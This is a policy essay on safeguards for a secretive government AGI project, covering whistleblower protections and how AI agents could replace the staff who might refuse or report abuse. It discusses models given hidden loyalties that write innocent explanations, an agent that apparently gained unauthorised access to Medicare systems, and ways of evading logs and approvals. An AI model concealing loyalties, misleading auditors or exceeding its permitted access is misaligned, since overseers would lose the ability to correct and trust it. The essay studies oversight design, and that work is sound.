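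The fourth clause moves part of the clearance decision outside the agency. The Supreme Court wrote in *Egan* that courts defer on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress can provide for review. Because the government would again invoke the President's control of secrets, the clause lets the project choose to pay compensation instead of restoring access. A determined director can therefore still remove a witness from the project, but the project must compensate her, a judge will examine his reasons, and her report will already have reached Congress.

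The equity clause matters because many staff will come from AI companies or remain on their payroll. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, but a researcher on a secret project could not count on such coverage.

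Current law might not cover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing that engineers at Anthropic have median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court counted only salary as back pay, an engineer could lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year out of work. Courts have treated claims for unvested shares as speculative, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Most of these companies are private, so employees often depend on company-run sales to turn shares into cash. The clause therefore also has to cover exclusion from those sales.

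Researchers on work visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. A project that brings in staff from allied countries should secure the same protection from the immigration authorities before those staff start work.

A charter should also forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO finding that broad secrecy agreements silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission already treats imposing such an agreement as an offence in itself, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty.

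Finally, officials who retaliate should be penalised personally. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to $10,000 for individuals and 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for companies, with prison for deliberate retaliation, though prison sentences would be rare. For a state project, a more useful penalty may be automatic removal from any post with authority over staff or models, since a director who wants to misuse an AGI will care more about losing his access than about a $10,000 fine.

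### Signs that protection is failing

The charter should require the inspector to tell Congress every quarter how many people refused or reported something, how long each decision took, and how many of those people still had their access, grade and pay a year later. The inspector should compare these people with colleagues in similar jobs who had done neither.

A suspicious pattern can appear even when few staff make reports. Suppose that the project suspends the access of 2 per cent of its staff in an ordinary year. If six people made reports and two of them lost access within the year, the probability of at least two suspensions by coincidence would be about 0.6 per cent. That would not prove retaliation in either case, but it would justify an outside investigation of both.

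Some failures will be visible in the enforcing bodies before they appear in the figures, such as a vacancy that leaves the reviewing body without a quorum or a deadline that officials repeatedly miss without consequences. The charter should provide that, when this happens, the freeze on reprisals stays in force and any case without a ruling after 60 days goes to a federal judge.

A year without any reports is the hardest result to interpret, because it may mean that nothing went wrong or that staff kept quiet. To learn more, the inspector can have someone outside the project run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they saw a prohibited act and whether they told anyone. If even a few say they saw one and kept quiet, the inspector should first ask what they were afraid of.

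## Keeping the protections effective when AI does most of the work

An inspector's survey can uncover a prohibited act only if somebody on the staff saw it. Until now the director has needed an engineer to plant a hidden loyalty to himself in the model. If he can give the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, there may be no engineer to refuse the order or report it.

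### What the staff protections lose

Davidson and colleagues (2025) described this danger for AI projects, governments and armies, and O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) described it for the US executive branch. Between them, they identify three problems: fewer people know of an abuse, a leader can replace anyone who refuses, and the work may be over before anyone hears a complaint.

Many researchers now need the most capable models to do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI can do the research, a project could restrict those models to a few senior leaders. Staff may not notice the change. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) reports that some AI labs already limit, for security reasons, which technical staff can use the next model. An engineer who lost her access would have no cause for alarm and might not know who still had it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the My Lai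 massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because employees and officers spoke up. They argue that developers will build government AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may give those systems their most controversial work.

A refusal also hinders the director less when he has AI agents. Instead of finding another person with the same skills who will keep quiet, he can give an agent the instruction the engineer refused. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI systems to share officials' motives for resisting a president, such as fear of prosecution or moral objections. They expect developers to optimise these systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. The South Korean commanders who obeyed slowly in 2024 gave parliament time to vote, which obedient agents would not have done.

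AI systems can also act faster than courts and legislatures. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that judges may be unable to stop unlawful action in time. Its victims would then have to seek remedies afterwards, which are hard to win against the federal government. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines a military AI system that detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and takes the attacker's air defences offline within three minutes. An officer is told at 3:51, the president finds out over breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the TV news.

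All three staff protections weaken when AI does most of the work. An oath has less influence on a director who works alone with agents, because nobody who heard him swear it is there to remind him. A refusal right still protects the engineer's job, but the director no longer needs his help. Staff can still report to Congress, but they have nothing to report if nobody witnessed what happened, and a report made after the altered model is in use may come too late to prevent harm.

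It is less clear how soon this will matter. Davidson and colleagues say their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, while O'Keefe and colleagues think many of the risks could arise with systems that already exist or are in development. Automation also does not guarantee obedience. Commercial models already refuse some requests, and Davidson and colleagues expect pressure on developers to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms. But in a state project, the people who decide what a model refuses may work for the director, who can order a version that refuses less.

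### How group size changes the chance of a report

Suppose that each person who knows about an abuse has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. With 20 people it is 9.5 per cent, and with five it is 2.5 per cent. These figures only illustrate the effect of group size, since nobody has measured the real rate on such a project. Better protection could make up for the missing witnesses, but to match the chance with 1,000 people, it would have to raise each person's chance of reporting to 22 per cent in a group of 20, or 63 per cent in a group of five.

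The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues are often under the same pressure. Suppose there is an even chance that the director has frightened the whole staff into silence, perhaps by dismissing a popular colleague. If he has not, each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 1,000 people falls from 99.3 to 50 per cent. For 20 people, it falls only from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent. A large staff is therefore a strong check only if the director cannot intimidate everyone at once.

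Compartments reduce the number of witnesses. If a project divides 1,000 people into 50 groups of 20 and the abuse happens inside one group, only 20 people can report it. A director could also split the job so that each person sees only a harmless piece, and then nobody may know enough to object.

AI can also make each remaining witness less likely to speak. Rozenshtein describes how the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to a 2025 email offering them deferred resignation. He argues that the same technology could assess every work message for loyalty or dissent. An engineer who expects such monitoring will hesitate even to ask a colleague whether an order seems wrong.

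### What the laboratories report about automation

The best public evidence on how far automation has gone comes from the companies themselves, which use different measures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. This figure measures the volume of code and does not reflect the importance of the decisions behind it. Estimates for earlier periods conflict. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their labs' code by February 2025, whereas Anthropic puts Claude's share before that month in the low single digits. The insiders may have worked at other companies or counted differently.

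Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026 it said that the share had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside auditor might have rated it differently.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that humans still had to intervene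 in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's measure of agents' work shows how much the company gives them to do, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and urged companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

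These figures don't show how many people are in a position to notice wrongdoing. A project whose agents write most of the code may still have an engineer who reads every change and could well notice a hidden loyalty. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That means people are still checking the work, but the bottleneck also gives managers a reason to cut back on review.

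Staff numbers could fall sharply even if people stay in charge. The Decoder summarises one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If 10,000 people knew of an abuse and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, a report would be practically certain. With 100 people, the chance of a report would be 39 per cent.

### Eleven days of work and a 21-day clock

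Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and rewrote it in 11 days using AI agents that only he supervised. A rewrite is easier to automate than research, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. But retraining a model to favour one person could also be a short, well-defined job.

If a staff member reported an 11-day job of that kind on its first day, her complaint could take 21 days to reach Congress under the urgent-concern procedure. When the agents finished, the inspector general would still have three days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and the committees might receive it ten days after the work ended. A seven-day limit would help if she reported at once, but if she noticed the problem on the fifth day, her report could still arrive a day after the job was done.

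More capable systems would widen the gap. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works around the clock would do 30 days' worth of human thinking in one day, and 630 days' worth in 21 days.

Staff may also learn what an AI system has done too late to trigger any deadline. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to the systems of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, and the company discovered this only later. Until then, its staff could not have objected to what the agent was doing or reported it. A charter therefore cannot assume that the people who run a system can see what it does.

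The charter also has to slow down irreversible steps, because faster complaints will not solve this alone. An engineer's power to pause a training run for an hour does not allow enough time for an investigation. The project could instead hold every new model for ten days before anyone may deploy it, copy it elsewhere or use it to train a successor. Staff could test the model during that time, and a complaint that must reach Congress within seven days would arrive before the hold ended if someone filed it in the first three days. For a project that produces a model every 90 days, the hold would take up about 11 per cent of each cycle. The government might find that unacceptable in a war, so the charter should specify who can shorten the hold and require them to tell Congress the same day.

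### Keeping enough people informed

Davidson and colleagues want a significant number of a project's employees to know what its AI systems can do, who is using them and for what purpose. They give no figure, and although a drafter can estimate one, it depends heavily on how safe staff feel reporting. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one report, a project would need 460 informed people if each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, but only 45 if each had a 5 per cent chance. A minimum number of informed staff and strong protection from retaliation therefore work best together.

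Security officials will want as few people as possible to have access, but Harris and Harris warn that a lab's most advanced work could end up in the hands of one person. A witness needs to know the purpose of a training run, see the data and be able to question the results, but she does not need to control the model or hold a copy of it. Some of the information she sees would still interest a spy, so the project should vet her like everyone else with access.

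The director could meet a minimum number on paper by filling the list with people who cannot understand a training log, or by choosing everyone from one loyal team. The charter should require relevant expertise and spread the places across teams with different managers. Every member of the project should also be able to see who can use each model, so that staff notice a quiet reduction in access.

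### Requiring people to approve the important steps

A human approval point is a step in the project's work that cannot go ahead without the consent of named people. It guarantees that a few people hear about an order before it is carried out and can refuse it, and an AI agent cannot consent in their place. Harris and Harris list two questions for designers: how many people should have to sign off independently on major decisions, and which decisions count as major.

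Suppose that five people review an improper order and each would independently approve it with a probability of 0.5. The order passes 3.1 per cent of the time if all five must consent, and half the time if three are enough. Both figures rise sharply if the leader picks approvers who would each approve it with a probability of 0.9. Requiring unanimity can also block proper orders, as the last row of the table shows, assuming each approver would accept a proper order with a probability of 0.95.

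| Order and approvers | Each person's chance of consenting | Order passes if all five must agree | Order passes if three of five suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper order, independent approvers | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |
| Improper order, approvers chosen by the leader | 90% | 59% | 99% |
| Proper order | 95% | 77% | 99.9% |

Who appoints the approvers matters more here than the voting rule, since five loyal approvers who must all agree pass an improper order more often than five independent ones deciding by bare majority. If the leader picks only two of the five and all must consent, an improper order passes about 10 per cent of the time (0.9² × 0.5³). These results assume that the approvers judge separately. If four of them follow the chair, the project in effect has one approver. Each should therefore decide in writing before learning what the others think.

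Unanimity would stop almost a quarter of proper orders in this example. A project could accept that for a few grave steps if a judge can quickly settle disagreements, but not for daily work. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more signatures for research that uses more computing power, because such work carries a greater risk of hidden loyalties that others cannot detect. But computing power should not be the only test, because they also warn that fine-tuning, in which technical staff routinely train an existing model further, could remove the model's safeguards.

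Too many approval points would make each one meaningless. Rozenshtein warns that rules requiring a human in the loop could become rubber-stamping. An approver who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She will approve nearly everything, and the director can then cite her signature as evidence of human oversight.

The approvers also need control over the machines. Fisher points out that a committee depends on other people to carry out its decisions, and that any of them can warn it of misconduct. If an AI system does this work and obeys only its user, the committee may never learn that the user has ignored its decisions. The project should therefore build the approvals into its computing system, so that a training job cannot start without all the required digital signatures. An administrator could bypass the signature requirement, so no administrator should be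 able to change it alone.

### Giving replaceable staff real influence

Davidson and colleagues would keep separate human teams in charge of a model's rules, its training data and its training even after AI can do all of that work. Automation threatens this separation because one agent can easily do all three jobs. Each team therefore needs its own agents and permissions, and the director's agents must not be able to write to all three systems. People on different teams could still conspire, but the director would have to recruit each of them.

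They also say that employees should keep their influence over AI development after AI can replace them, but they do not explain how. One answer is to attach that influence to posts that the director cannot abolish. The charter could set a minimum number of human staff for each stage and require the reviewing court's consent for any reduction. Staff could also elect a member of the project's board, who would have the same access to the project's models as the director.

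The draft refusal clause lets the project give most refused tasks to someone else, who must first read the refuser's reasons. A second engineer may be persuaded by those reasons, but an agent built to obey would probably carry on. The project should therefore be able to give a refused task to an agent only if another person has read the reasons and accepted responsibility for the task in writing. If the task may be a prohibited act, no person or agent should do it before the court rules.

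People who only watch machines gradually lose the skill to judge what they see, so critics will have a point when they object that the government would be paying people to do just that. The project could give its reviewers regular work of their own, such as rebuilding part of a training dataset by hand or planting a harmless hidden objective for colleagues to find. These exercises would take time but would show whether the reviewers could still catch a real hidden objective.

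### Logs that outsiders can read

When AI agents do the work, much of the evidence is in the records of their instructions and actions. Forethought proposes logging the government's AI use comprehensively and making the logs federal records, which officials may not lawfully destroy at will. It notes that government contracts with AI companies often bar the companies from keeping data. If the government does not keep the logs either, later investigators will lack much of the evidence they need.

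A useful log would record who gave each instruction, which model received it, what files the agent changed and how much computing power it used. Davidson and colleagues recommend that reviewers compare this activity with each person's official duties. They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, which is a short code computed from the model's contents that changes if anyone alters the model. A project can protect its logs similarly by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry, so that deleting one creates a detectable mismatch.

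The director must not control the only copy of the log. The project should send the log continuously to a secure system run by the inspector, where cleared congressional staff can read it. This would make the log a target for spies. Davidson and colleagues note that it could also expose a company to lawsuits. Keeping the model out of the log and limiting who can search it would reduce the security risk.

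Human reviewers cannot check everything AI systems do. If they check a random 1 per cent of actions, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one step of a plot that takes 100 improper actions, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a plot that takes one. Davidson and colleagues likewise argue that review after the fact helps mainly when an abuser needs many harmful responses from a model. Reviewers should therefore check every action of certain kinds, such as changes to what a model refuses to do, and sample the rest.

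### AI systems that refuse or raise the alarm

If AI agents replace the people who might refuse or report, developers could train the agents to do some of both. Under law-following AI, a proposal Forethought supports, government systems would obey the law as well as their instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such systems could comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, or alert Congress in appropriate cases. Davidson and colleagues propose "AI whistleblowing", in which a system warns independent parties if someone asks it to help with a coup.

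These systems could do some things better than staff. A model that reliably refused to plant hidden loyalties would do so at any hour, and a director could not threaten its career. It could also see every request, whereas an engineer sees only her own part of the work. Such a model might replace much of the human resistance to routine orders that plainly break the law.

An AI trained to follow the law would do worse when the law is unclear or silent. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a project replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. The AI complies when someone asks it to insert hidden loyalties, because doing so may not be illegal. They also ask what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law requires. A director could also mislead the AI, because AI systems usually know less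 about their circumstances than human staff do and cannot easily check what they are told.

If a system wrongly raised the alarm once in every 100,000 tasks and did a million tasks a day, overseers would receive ten false reports daily. A model that can send messages out of a secret project could also be used to steal from it. The model's reports should therefore go to one fixed address inside the secure system, where a person decides what happens next.

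Copies of one model are not independent witnesses, because they are likely to make the same mistake, whereas engineers have different histories and consciences. Whoever retrains the model can also remove its willingness to refuse from every copy at once. Using models from several developers would restore some independence, but a single centralised project might have no rival with models of similar ability.

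People therefore still have to verify how the project trained these systems. A director who can secretly change the model can stop it from refusing his orders and from reporting him, and the altered model may still behave perfectly in tests. In the hidden-objective experiment, the teams that found the objective had access to the training data. Davidson and colleagues would ideally also give auditors the training code, the history of changes to it and the code that generated the data. They warn that an audit by the project itself would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems that carry it out might share the hidden loyalty. At least part of the check has to use records that people outside the director's control can inspect, and those people need the same protection from retaliation as the engineer.

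### Whether AI work is easier to audit

Automation could also make abuse harder to hide. Forethought argues that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans" because they reason in writing and leave a trail that a second AI system can search. Two officials can plan a crime on a walk without leaving a trace, but a director who works through agents has to give them instructions, which a complete log would preserve. An investigator could search months of such work in an afternoon, whereas human witnesses forget, protect their friends or refuse to talk.

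This advantage is real only if the logs are complete and beyond the director's control. The system's written reasoning also has to reflect what it is actually doing, and a model with a hidden loyalty might write innocent explanations. The AI that reads the logs must not come from the same compromised source, and someone must have the authority and time to act on what that AI finds. Rozenshtein is pessimistic about all this in national security, where secrecy surrounds AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. Forethought itself says that legislatures often lack access and capacity.

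If those conditions hold, automated work may be easier to investigate than human work. But investigators usually need a reason to look, and staff who understand the project can give them one. AI might make it safer for staff to come forward. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could give executive branch whistleblowers an anonymous and untraceable way to pass information to inspectors general and Congress. On a project with 20 informed people, software can't fully hide who sent a report, but it could remove clues such as writing style.

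### A draft clause

A charter could turn these remedies into rules.

> 1. At least 45 qualified people, from at least three teams with different managers, must be able to examine the purpose, data and results of every training run for a model that others will use. The project may not reduce this number, or the human staff in control of any stage of development, without the reviewing court's consent.
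> 2. Five named people must all consent before anyone changes what a model refuses to do, grants access to a model without safeguards, or turns off a log. The director may appoint one of them. The computing system must block the step until all five have signed. If they disagree, the director may ask the court to decide within three days.
> 3. If a person refuses a task, no AI agent may do it until another person has read the reasons and accepted responsibility in writing. If the task may be a prohibited act, no person or AI agent may do it until the court rules.
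> 4. The project must log every instruction to an AI agent and every action the agent takes, and immediately send a copy to the inspector. Cleared staff of the named members may read it.
> 5. No one may deploy a new model, copy it outside the project or use it to train another until ten days after its training ends. If a report about the model is open, the court may extend this period.
> 6. An AI system does not count as a person for any purpose in this clause.

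The figure of 45 assumes that each informed person has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, which is optimistic if staff are frightened. If the inspector's surveys show that people are keeping quiet, Congress should raise that figure as well as improve the protection. On the earlier assumptions, an improper order would pass about 6 per cent of the time if the director chose one approver and the other four were independent.

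A determined director will look for work that falls outside the definitions. He might call a new model an experiment that nobody else will use, then deploy it in an emergency. The fifth paragraph therefore covers deployment, and the log should record when the model first ran and on whose orders. He could also ask the President to suspend the whole clause on national security grounds. If the President agreed, the project's human staff would at least know that the approvals had stopped, and they could still tell Congress.
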